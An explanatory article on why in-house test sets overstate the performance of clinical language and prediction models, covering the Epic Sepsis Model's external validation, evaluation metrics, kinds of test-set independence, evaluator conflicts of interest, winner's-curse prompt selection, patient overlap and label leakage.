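# Independent validation datasets for clinical language models, and why in-house test sets overstate performance

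## Testing language models on clinical records: the background

Clinical language models work with the text of patient care, such as progress notes, discharge letters, radiology reports and other contents of the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital patient file of coded fields and free-text notes. Developers usually test a model first on an in-house test set, meaning records from the same source as the data they used to build it. Models often score higher on this set than on records from another hospital or from patients who arrive a year later. The same problem appeared in medicine before large language models, and one widely discussed case involved a far simpler program.

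### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health record software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each inpatient every 15 minutes for the risk of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is not a language model but a logistic regression that multiplies items from the record by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk.

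Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model was based on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). The model raised alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

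Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Epic had taken its cases from billing codes, and had dated the onset from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan authors, said that Epic had in essence trained its program on the cases that doctors noticed, timed to the moment when they noticed them, even though "clinicians miss sepsis". The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and threw out scores that came after a clinician had already stepped in. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its own analysis wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." So the Michigan test changed the hospital and the definition of the target together, and the fall to 0.63 mixes the two effects. (Label definitions are one of several reasons why scores drop between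 hospitals.)

Other external tests of this first version gave AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to the tally in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The best of those results alone would have made Epic's figure look sound.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that each site trains it locally on a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so the developer's results held up.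 The first version, running silently on the same patients, reached 0.65 to 0.84.

That is a good result, but all four health systems had tuned the second version on their own past patients before switching it on, so the study gives no evidence of how it would perform untuned. The cut-off score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so using Emory's cut-off at Michigan would miss far more than 40% of cases. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still running the first version in August 2025.

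### What clinical language models do

A large language model learns patterns from a very large body of text and can then generate or classify text. Hospitals use these models in roughly four ways. The models extract facts from notes, such as whether a patient smokes or which diagnoses belong on the problem list. They predict outcomes, such as a return to hospital within 30 days. They answer clinicians' questions about patients, and they condense long stays into discharge summaries. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) add agents, which plan and carry out a chain of steps, such as those needed to review a whole medical record.

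Scoring methods depend on the model's task. For extraction, a person can read the note and determine the correct answer. For prediction, evaluators wait for the outcome or look up what happened to past patients. A summary has no single correct wording, so evaluators rely on clinicians with a scoring guide or on a second language model as judge. Each method uses a reference standard, meaning the labels or judgements that determine whether the output is right. McKinney and colleagues point out that the rigour of these standards varies widely, from codes already in the chart to the consensus of an expert panel. Epic's billing codes are at the weak end of that range.

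Developers make clinical language models in two broad ways. Some fine-tune an existing model, continuing its training on clinical examples, such as 5,000 discharge notes that nurses have labelled for falls. This changes the model's internal weights. Others write instructions for a general-purpose model, which was trained on broad text. *Understanding Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) describes most models in healthcare publications up to then as used "out of the box", with little work on the prompt.

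A fine-tuned model can learn one hospital's abbreviations, note templates and coding habits, which raises its score on an in-house test set that shares them. A general-purpose model has not been fine-tuned on the hospital's records, which removes one source of inflated scores. But companies seldom disclose their models' training data, so a tester may be unable to tell whether it included the test material. Many systems fall between these two cases. A team may leave the model's weights unchanged but spend weeks adjusting the prompt, the surrounding software and the choice of which notes to feed the model, all on one hospital's records. McKinney and colleagues extend the concern about overfitting to one site to that surrounding software.

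### Training, tuning and test data

Developers divide their data into three portions to avoid testing a model on the same notes they used to build it. A hospital with 10,000 labelled notes might use 7,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 2,000 for testing.

Developers use the training notes to adjust the model's weights. The model gives an answer, an algorithm compares it with the label and shifts the weights slightly towards the right answer, and this repeats many thousands of times. Developers use the tuning notes to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep and which of several candidate models to carry forward, but not to adjust the weights. They use the test notes once, at the end, to measure the performance of the chosen model.

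The tuning score tends to overstate the chosen model's performance because developers used that score to choose it. If 20 candidates are equally good, their scores on 1,000 notes will still differ by chance, and the one at the top got there by luck. That luck won't carry over to new notes, so its score on them will tend to be lower.

Machine-learning researchers often call the middle portion "validation data", while medical researchers use "validation" to mean measuring a finished model's performance, as in the title of the Michigan study. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) note the two meanings in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, and avoid the term "validation data" altogether. "Tuning data" is the clearer name for the middle portion.

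A hospital that uses a general-purpose model does not need to set aside records for training, but it still needs some for tuning. If a doctor tries 15 versions of a prompt on 200 notes and keeps the best, those notes are tuning data, even if they are called a test set, and the score on them is too high because the prompt was chosen for that score.

Collins and colleagues say that no patient should appear in both the training and test data, and that the test patients should be representative of the people on whom the model will be used. A careful random split of one hospital's patients meets the first condition, but it can meet the second only for that hospital in that period.

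### Reading a score

In this invented example, a model flags notes in which a patient has had a fall. A nurse reads 1,000 notes and finds a fall in 50 of them. The model flags 60 notes. The counts below compare the model's flags with the nurse's findings.

| | Note records a fall | Note records no fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the note | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 930 | 940 |
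| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged notes that were correctly flagged, here 40 of 60, or 0.67. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that is closer to the lower value. In this example it is 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73.

Plain accuracy is much higher, at 97%, but it is nearly useless here. As McKinney and colleagues point out using the same 5% rate, a model that never flags anything would be 95% accurate and would miss every case.

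Precision and F1 also depend on how common a condition is, so they can change when the model moves to another hospital. If only 10 notes in 1,000 record a fall there, and the model works exactly as well as before on notes with and without a fall, it finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 21 of the other 990. Precision falls from 0.67 to 0.28, and F1 from 0.73 to 0.41, only because fewer notes record a fall. A drop in F1 between hospitals therefore means little until one knows how common the condition was in each.

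Calculating the AUC requires a score for each note, rather than just a yes or no, so that the notes can be ranked. In the example, 50 notes record a fall and 950 do not, which gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 possible pairs of one note of each kind. An AUC of 0.63 would mean that the model scores the note that records a fall higher in about 29,900 of those pairs. The AUC does not depend on the proportion of notes that record a fall, which makes it more convenient than F1 for comparing hospitals.

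The AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a set of notes a probability near 0.3 of recording a fall, about 30% of them do. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change, but women at very high risk would then appear safe enough to forgo the bigger operation.

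Van Calster and colleagues criticise the F1 score. They assessed 32 measures on whether a model with the correct probabilities always gets the best expected score, and on whether the measure either stays purely statistical or properly weighs the costs of the two kinds of error. Only F1 failed both criteria. In the ovarian cancer example, doctors often operate more extensively once the estimated risk reaches 10%, which amounts to accepting nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer treated properly. F1 cannot take such a ratio into account, and it ignores the patients whom the model correctly classified as negative. McKinney and colleagues, however, list F1 as useful where the condition is rare.

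The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Van Calster and colleagues are concerned with models that estimate a risk to guide a decision. For a model that reports whether a note mentions a fall, without giving a probability, precision and recall are the natural measures, and F1 is an acceptable summary if the report also gives both. For a model that predicts who will develop sepsis, F1 alone leaves out too much. McKinney and colleagues add a rule that works for both kinds of model. If users will only see a yes or no, evaluators should judge those answers and fix the cut-off before the test.

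The cut-off was also the main point of Epic's reply to the Michigan study. The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a recall of 33%, and raised 6,971 alerts, a precision of 12%. Clinicians would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. In a statement that Jercich quotes, Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. This is a fair point about the alerts, but a higher threshold would also have lowered the already poor recall. It would not have changed the AUC of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold.

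### How rarely the tests use real records

All of this requires pat records with known answers, which most published evaluations of medical language models don't use. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (about 23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials, which follow new cases and randomly assign who gets the model's help. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of those evaluated, and no model released in 2026 was included.

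An earlier review of 519 evaluations published up to early 2024 found that 5% used real patient care data, a figure that *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites as a reason for testing models in actual care. Some of the rise from 5% to 23% may be real, but the two reviews counted differently. The earlier one included preprints, and human reviewers categorised each study with help from GPT-4. Chen and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, covered a longer period, and relied on language models because there were too many papers to sort by hand. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) puts the 5% next to "fewer than one in two hundred", but that second figure is the 19 randomised trials as a share of all 4,609 studies. The figure that corresponds to the 5% is the 23%.

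The same paper argues that the successes most often cited as proof of readiness came from evaluations that left out diagnostically ambiguous patients or gave the model a complete and tidy history. Using real records does not solve this by itself, since a researcher can still select only the clear cases. McKinney and colleagues recommend taking consecutive cases, meaning every eligible patient in order of arrival, so that ambiguous cases are included. Even then, a hospital that tests a model on its own consecutive patients is using data from a single source, which may be the same source the developers used to build the model.

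## What makes a test set independent

The same records can be an independent test for one model and an in-house test for another. Four health systems ran both versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients. Those patients were outside data for the first version, which came already trained, but the second version had been tuned on earlier patients from the same health systems. Whether a test set is independent therefore depends on everything people did to build and choose the particular model.

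A test set is independent of a model, in the minimum sense, if its records played no part in building or choosing that model. Building includes pretraining, any fine-tuning on labelled notes, writing the prompt, setting the cut-off for raising a flag and choosing the rule that selects which notes the model receives. A practical check is whether the model, its prompt and its cut-off would have been exactly the same if the test records had never existed.

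A test set can be independent in the sense that it had no influence on the model's development, yet still closely resemble the training data. A random fifth of one hospital's patients, set aside until the final test, meets this definition even though the same doctors wrote their notes in the same templates as the training notes. If the test set influenced development, the score is inflated even for the hospital that ran the test. If it only resembles the training data, the score may be accurate for that hospital but provide little evidence of how the model would perform at another. An author who writes "independent test set" should therefore say what it was independent of.

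Regulators take a similar position. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators agree on common approaches to medical devices, set out ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Under the fourth, training and test sets should be "appropriately independent", and developers should address every potential source of dependence, including patients, sites and data acquisition. RAPS's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025), a report from a professional society for regulatory staff, calls the ten principles practically identical to those that US, UK and Canadian regulators presented in 2021. The word "appropriately" is vague, and the principle ties the extent of external validation to risk without specifying how much testing each level of risk requires. An item in the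 MI-CLAIM checklist for papers on clinical AI, reproduced in *The Reporting Quality of Machine Learning Studies on Pediatric Diabetes Mellitus*, calls for researchers to prove in the paper that the training and test sets are independent.

### The kinds of independence

If a hospital trains a model to flag falls, using discharge notes from 2023 and labels from its own nurses, the test set can differ from the development data in eight ways.

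An independent test set must at least contain different notes from the training set. This alone does very little to prevent overlap, because one patient may have a dozen notes and doctors copy text from one into the next. The same fall in the bathroom can be described in both sets.

A test set is more independent when none of its patients appear in the training data, which matters most when a few patients supply many cases. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical program that turns recorded visits into chart entries. Their 736 real cases came from only 168 patients. Splitting those cases at random instead of by patient would put many of the patients in both the training and test sets.

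In temporal validation, the hospital would test its 2023 model on patients from 2025, by which time new templates, staff or coding rules may have changed the notes. Notes written after the model was finished also can't have influenced it, as long as the model stays fixed. McKinney and colleagues suggest testing a locked version, because updates may draw on data from user activity. They also suggest sending each case as a separate request, so that earlier cases can't affect the answers to later ones.

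Test notes from a different hospital come from different doctors and patients, with different abbreviations and local habits about what to write down, but not necessarily from a different record system. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic, so about three in ten randomly chosen pairs would both use it, and the second hospital's notes may be in much the same format as the first's. A test set from a hospital with a different record system is more independent.

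Labellers matter because a model learns their judgement along with the facts. If a hospital's nurses count "found on floor" as a fall, a model trained on their labels will tend to do the same, and those nurses will mark it correct. Nurses elsewhere may disagree, so a lower score on their labels may come from a different definition rather than a weaker model, as in the Michigan sepsis test. Readers can't tell which unless the study states both definitions.

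An evaluator other than the developer designs the test, picks the measure and cut-off, decides which records to exclude, and publishes the result whatever it is.

The strictest kind of independent test set contains only data that the developer has never seen. A developer can keep another hospital's notes out of training and still read them, study the model's errors on them and adjust the next version. A closed test set, which an outside party holds and does not share, prevents this.

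The eight kinds of independence can occur in any combination. For example, a company that tests its own product at 20 new hospitals changes the site but not the evaluator, while a university group that tests the same product on a random sample of the development hospital's patients changes the evaluator but not the site. Neither result can substitute for the other.

### Reproducibility and transportability

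Justice, Covinsky and Berlin (1999) drew a related distinction in *Assessing the Generalizability of Prognostic Information* for systems that predict a patient's outlook, such as cancer staging. They called a system reproducible if it is accurate for new patients from the same population as the development data, and transportable if it is accurate for patients from a different but plausibly related population. Because they treated the system as a black box and judged only its predictions, the distinction carries over easily to language models.

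The 1999 paper lists five ways in which the new population can differ: historical period, place, method of data collection, spectrum of disease and length of follow-up. It also sets out a hierarchy of validation, which the reference site Medical Algorithms summarises in six levels. Level 0 is an internal test at one location. Level 1 is a prospective test at the same location, and level 2, called "independent", requires a second location. The higher levels add more locations, then more groups, and finally several time intervals. "Prospective" and "independent" were therefore already separate levels in 1999, though authors still blur the distinction.

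ePrognosis, a University of California, San Francisco website, still uses the distinction to grade prognostic scores. According to its *How We Sort*, the site rates a score "very good" if it stays accurate in a national sample or in heterogeneous populations, and "moderate" if it has had some test of reproducibility or transportability but nothing better.

Testing a model at a second hospital doesn't necessarily test its transportability. If the hospital is across town and has a similar case mix, meaning its patients are similar in age, severity, disease and how often they fall, a good score there shows reproducibility and little else. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two groups of patients before they look at the score. For language models they should also compare the notes, because two hospitals can treat nearly identical patients and write about them very differently.

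A model that fails on new patients from its own hospital has probably learned quirks of its training notes, and needs more data or a simpler design. A model that does well on those patients but fails at another hospital may only need tuning on that hospital's records.

### Five words for test data

Authors often use the following words as though they meant the same thing.

| Word | What it tells the reader | What it leaves open |
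|---|---|---|
| Held-out | The developers kept these records out of training | Whether the records come from the same hospital, period and labellers, and whether they helped to choose the model |
| External | The records come from a different source | Who ran the test, how different the patients were, and whether the developers had already looked at the records |
| Independent | The records played no part in building or choosing the model | Which of the eight kinds of independence apply |
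| Prospective | The model runs on patients as they arrive | Whether the hospital is the one that built the model |
| Real-world | The records come from actual care | Everything about how the records relate to the model |

Even regulators can be loose about independence. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) presents external validation as a check on whether performance generalises beyond the training environment, but its example is a test on a dataset "separate from training data". A random split of one hospital's notes would fit that example without testing whether performance generalises beyond that hospital.

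A prospective test protects well against influence, because the patient's outcome doesn't exist yet when the model makes its prediction. In silent testing, the model runs in the normal workflow but clinicians don't see its output, so it can't alter the care whose result it predicts. McKinney and colleagues rank silent deployment between tests on past records and randomised trials as evidence. If the silent test runs at the hospital that built the model, however, the test data differ from the development data only in date.

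"Real-world" is the weakest label for a test set because it excludes only exam questions and invented cases. Real records also don't give a neutral picture of illness. The IMDRF draft warns that health records reflect decisions influenced by cost and patients' preferences, so the data may not generalise to every setting.

### Hard cases

A sister hospital in the same group may not be an independent test site, because it may share the record system, the note templates, some of the doctors and some of the patients with the hospital that built the model. The developer should at least remove patients who appear at both. The sister hospital is the right place to test a model that the group wants to use in all its hospitals, but the results are weak evidence of how the model will perform outside the group.

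Many researchers use MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which they can download once they have credentials. A hospital in another country that trains a small model from scratch on its own notes can treat MIMIC-IV as fully external. It is less clear whether the dataset is external to a general-purpose model. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a paper on radiology research, raises the independence of test data as an issue for these models because developers pre-train them on vast amounts of open data. If the developer keeps its training text secret, researchers should report that independence is unknown. Dates sometimes settle the question, since a model that finished training before a dataset existed can't have learned from it.

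Access rules only partly keep test answers out of training data, because researchers publish material derived from restricted records. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), for example, includes 400 questions about 43 MIMIC-IV patients. The notes require credentialed access, but the questions, reference answers and model outputs are public. A model trained later may therefore have the answers in its training data even without the notes, and this contamination can raise its score considerably.

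A hospital's test of a purchased model on its own notes is more independent than it may seem, because the vendor developed the model elsewhere, so the site, patients and evaluator all differ. This is called local validation, and its result is the most relevant one for that hospital. The test is compromised if the vendor's engineers tuned the product on those same notes while installing it, or if the hospital contributed records to the vendor's training data years before. The hospital can easily ask about both. It also has to know which model it tested, because many products are built on another company's general-purpose model, and the IMDRF draft lists changes in such models as a cause of declining performance. A hospital that has already signed the contract also isn't an entirely disinterested evaluator.

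An external set can also lose its independence. If a team uses another hospital's notes to pick the best of several prompts, those notes become tuning data, just as in-house notes would. The team could instead choose the prompt using notes from half of the patients and report the score on notes from the rest.

The Hyperscribe study suggests that reusing a test set doesn't always inflate the score. Shah and colleagues ran seven successive versions on the same 823 cases, 736 real and 87 synthetic. The first four versions, with changes to prompts, guardrails and structure, had median scores between 83.3% and 84.0%. The fifth used newer underlying models from OpenAI and Anthropic and reached 94.7%, and the last two stayed near that level. If the team had been fitting its prompts to the test cases, scores would probably have risen across the first four versions, but they didn't. The newer models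 are the likelier explanation for the jump. Even so, Canvas can no longer treat the 823 cases as fresh for any later version.

### Who runs the test and who pays

A developer that runs its own evaluation has a conflict of interest even when it uses the right records. It chooses the definition of a correct answer, the measure and the exclusions, and it profits if the score is high. These choices can skew the score without anyone cheating, as Epic's definition of sepsis showed. A developer's figure can still be right, as Epic's second version showed, but readers can't tell until somebody else tests the model.

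Some vendors pay outside clinicians to do the grading. Canvas funded 20 clinicians to write scoring guides for Hyperscribe. They worked 919 hours over five months, or about $92,000 of time at the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues assume. For each case, a clinician compared three to five notes from different Hyperscribe versions, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria for a good note. A language model then scored each of those two notes three times against the criteria. The team accepted a guide only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

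This makes the labels partly independent. Outside clinicians wrote the criteria from their own judgement, but the company supplied the cases, limited the study to faithful documentation rather than the quality of clinical decisions, and offered only its own product's notes for comparison. Five of the clinicians are co-authors, alongside four Canvas employees or contractors. Shah and colleagues declare all of this. The fee is probably a smaller problem than the design, since somebody has to pay for expert time. Guides that separate Hyperscribe's good notes from its bad ones can show that one version is better than another, but not how Hyperscribe compares with a rival product or with a doctor's own notes.

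ClinicalBench is a clearer case because one person held nearly every role. Stinard, an emergency physician, designed the benchmark, built the system under test, produced the first reference answers and did the main audit. Stinard also founded Sulci.ai, a start-up exploring uses of the technology. The system, EpiKG, turns a patient's notes into a network of facts. It records whether each fact is present, absent, possible or about a relative, then retrieves facts based on the type of question. The main comparison was between Claude Opus 4.6 with EpiKG and the same model with no access to the patient's record.

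Three physicians, Stinard, Cindy Hird (a senior physician) and Shaheera Nadeem (a resident), graded the answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them. The table shows the share of answers that counted as correct under different ways of combining their votes.

| Who had to judge the answer correct | Model alone | Model with EpiKG | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
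| Stinard | 28% | 64% | +36 |
| Hird | 24% | 54% | +30 |
| Nadeem | 64% | 66% | +2 |
| At least two of the three | 40% | 64% | +24 |
| Both Hird and Nadeem | 24% | 46% | +22 |
| Either Hird or Nadeem | 64% | 74% | +10 |

Stinard reports a gain of 24.0 points with the author's votes and 22.0 without them (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 31.5). The small difference is weak evidence that the author had little influence, because removing Stinard also changed the rule from two votes out of three to two out of two, which leaves the decision largely to the stricter grader. Hird passed 12 of the 50 answers from the model alone, and Nadeem passed the same 12. If a pass from either outside physician is enough, the gain shrinks to 10 points.

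Nadeem is the only grader whom Stinard describes as having no prior relationship with the author. Nadeem found almost no gain, but that result isn't decisive either. Nadeem passed 65 of the 100 answers, against 46 for Stinard and 39 for Hird, and seldom used the "partially correct" grade. Passing 64% of the answers from a model that couldn't see the record suggests a loose standard. By Stinard's calculation, Nadeem's grades are as compatible with no true gain as with one of up to about 22 points. An independent grader removes the conflict of interest, but graders also need to apply a common standard, and these three had written instructions but no practice round.

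Many of the reference answers were also defective. Software had produced them from the notes, and 54 corrections were made later. Stinard audited 120 questions and found that 56% had defective reference answers, while the two outside physicians put the rate at 61% to 64%. A common error was to read "history of heart failure" as a resolved condition, when doctors use the phrase for a chronic illness. EpiKG also relies on software that labels facts in this way, and if it makes the same mistake, an automatic scorer will count its wrong answer as correct. Stinard argues that the defects hid some of the benefit, since the gain rose to 41 points on questions with sound reference answers, but that figure comes from Stinard's own grading.

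EpiKG's original main result was a 39.5-point gain measured by an automatic keyword scorer, which Stinard now says does not measure clinical correctness. After an outside reviewer objected to Stinard's overlapping roles, Stinard switched the main result to a comparison that excluded the author's own votes. The grades already existed by then, and Stinard had not registered the analysis in advance. The gain on the keyword scorer was 8.8 points when EpiKG was compared with the same model using an ordinary document search, and the physicians did not grade that comparison. Stinard discloses all of this and says that the definitive test would be an independent replication on a benchmark written by someone else.

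## Errors that raise a score even for the hospital that ran the test

A hospital that will use a model only on its own patients can ignore most differences between itself and other hospitals, so an in-house test set is the right kind of data for estimating how the model will do on its next patients. The score can still be several points too high, and in some cases it is meaningless.

### Choosing the winner on the test notes

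When developers test many prompts and keep the one with the highest score, that score is partly luck. Suppose a team writes 20 prompts for flagging falls, and each would be right on exactly 80% of all the notes the hospital will ever produce. The team scores every prompt on the same 200 labelled notes. Each score typically misses 80% by about one standard error, which is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, which is 5.3 points. The team should therefore expect its winning prompt to score about 85% on the test but be right on only 80% of the hospital's notes.

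Real prompts don't err independently, because they are all tested on the same notes, and most of them fail on a garbled note. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess falls to 3.7 points, and if the prompts are nearly copies of one another, with a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 1.7. Using 800 notes instead of 200 would also halve the excess. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a tutorial for social scientists, calls this effect the winner's curse.

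Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran into this error when they used a language model to compare transcripts of medical consultations with the notes written from them and spot facts the notes left out. To improve the model's instructions they used GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples, shows the mistakes to a second model, has that model rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrite if it scores better. The score rose 5 to 7 points on the 20 consultations used to decide which rewrites to keep, but the gain did not appear on 47 others that the team had set aside before the search began. The consultations came from public research collections and scripts written for the study, so the result concerns prompt searches on clinical text, not on hospital files.

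A smaller test set makes it easier to mistake chance for improvement. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026), which describes a system that writes artificial notes from coded records, revised its prompt three times and re-scored it on the same 10 patients. The pass rate went from 88.4% to 83.9%, then 91.6%, then 94.2%. The last increase is four more passes among 155 encounters, which could easily be chance. The paper correctly calls these patients a development cohort. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale* also repeatedly adjusted its prompts on the same 100 patients, but calls them an "initial test set". It used GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, both now several generations old.

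A search can also produce real gains, and then it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), prompts from GEPA mostly beat the starting prompt on a separate test set, particularly when GPT-5 proposed the rewrites. The researchers still suspect that the search overfitted one model's prompt to the data used to choose it.

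Two other projects found little or no drop on fresh notes, but neither is conclusive. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), an automated loop refined prompts on 150 discharge summaries, and the result barely changed on 150 unseen summaries. However, the study measured how well different prompts agreed with each other, and prompts can agree on a wrong answer. In *Decoding Complications*, GPT-5.4 sorted free-text entries from stroke registries. Its F1 score rose from 88.9% to 92.4% on the development entries after a prompt revision, then reached 96.5% on 300 held-out entries. The held-out entries had different labels, agreed by two clinicians, and a different weighting, so the higher score doesn't rule out overfitting. Against the first round of annotation, the revised prompt scored 88.3% rather than 92.4% on the development entries. Changing the labels alone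 therefore moved the score by about four points, as much as the winner's curse might.

Publishing a maximum score is fine if readers know that it is a maximum. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) had 12 language models vote on 3,076 medical questions and tried every possible committee. The best of the 495 four-model committees scored 89.4%, against 88.3% for the best single model. Nananukul and Kejriwal state that they picked this committee with hindsight, so its score is a ceiling on what voting could gain.

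*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* covered 246 radiology studies, of which 41% gave their full prompts and 26% gave none. Even a paper that prints its final prompt in full may leave out how many others the team discarded. Of the 82 studies in the review that compared three or more readers, human or machine, only 15 adjusted their p-values for the number of comparisons.

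### Patients on both sides of the split

Suppose 40% of the test notes come from patients who also have notes in the training set. The model is right on 95% of these and on 75% of notes from new patients. Its accuracy on the whole test set is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%, which is 8 points higher than its accuracy on new patients.

The 40% in this example is modest. If every patient has two notes and the team randomly assigns 80% of all notes to training, then 80% of the test notes come from patients whose other note is in the training set. With a dozen notes per patient, practically every test patient is also a training patient. Some training patients will return to the hospital, and a score of 83% would be correct if they supplied 40% of future notes. But after training stops, more notes come from new patients every month, and these are often the patients for whom the hospital most needs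 the model.

Copied text and labels that stay the same for years both explain some of a model's advantage on patients it has already seen. A patient who has heart failure on Monday still has it on Thursday, so a model that recognises the patient can give the right answer without having learned how notes describe heart failure.

Researchers have shown most clearly outside text that scores rise when the same person's data appears in both the training and test sets. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* covers a simple model that detects depression from brain recordings cut into short segments. When segments from one person could fall in both sets, the AUC was 0.9996. When each person's segments were kept in one set, it was 0.939. The researchers then trained a model only to recognise people, without showing it any diagnoses, and looked up the diagnosis of whomever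 it named. This separated depressed from healthy people perfectly. An AUC of 0.939 is still high, so the recordings probably contain some signal of depression, but a model could reach the near-perfect score without using it.

Patient overlap did not raise scores in a set of primary care notes. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* found that 18 of its 217 test notes, or 8.3%, came from patients with notes in the training set. When those 18 were removed, F1 rose slightly for all nine models, by 0.5 to 2.0 points, so the overlap had not inflated their scores. But the overlap was too small to show much. Even if a model scored 20 points higher on patients seen in training, as in the worked example, 18 notes would raise its total score by only about 1.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the best model's F1 ran from 62% to 82%.

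Keeping each patient's notes out of either the training set or the test set does not remove all repeated text, because different patients' notes share templates and stock phrases for a normal examination. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), which is about models that reveal patient details, warns that an exact match may be only boilerplate, and that a paraphrase can repeat one patient's story without matching a single phrase. Shared templates are a problem only when the model is used at another hospital, since the original hospital's notes will probably contain the same templates next year.

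A team can look for harmful overlap by comparing each test note with all the training notes. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) recommends plotting the share of test notes that have a near-duplicate in the training set at every similarity threshold, so that nobody can choose a threshold that makes the overlap look small. Somebody still has to read the closest pairs to see whether they share a template or a patient.

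### Text from after the moment of prediction

A model that warns of sepsis has to work before anyone has treated the patient. If the test includes notes that mention antibiotics, the model can detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. McKinney and colleagues use this example to explain temporal leakage, in which the test includes data from later in the patient's care than when the model would run. To avoid the same problem, the Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

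Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much label leakage can distort a result. Hospitals finalise the diagnosis codes for a stay only after the patient has left. The researchers took 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the public Boston dataset, and trained three conventional models to predict death in hospital from those codes alone. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976. Codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors, and nobody could have entered them early enough for the prediction to be useful.

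The test admissions came after the training admissions, and the researchers removed from the test set anyone who had also been a training patient. Neither precaution helped, because the late codes were in both the training and test data. The researchers also reviewed 100 studies that built prediction models on MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as input, although the dataset's documentation warns against it.

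In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) argued that a model that forecast new cases of high blood pressure suffered from data leakage. Its developers had validated it on data from the following year, but a later test period can't expose a leak that recurs every year.

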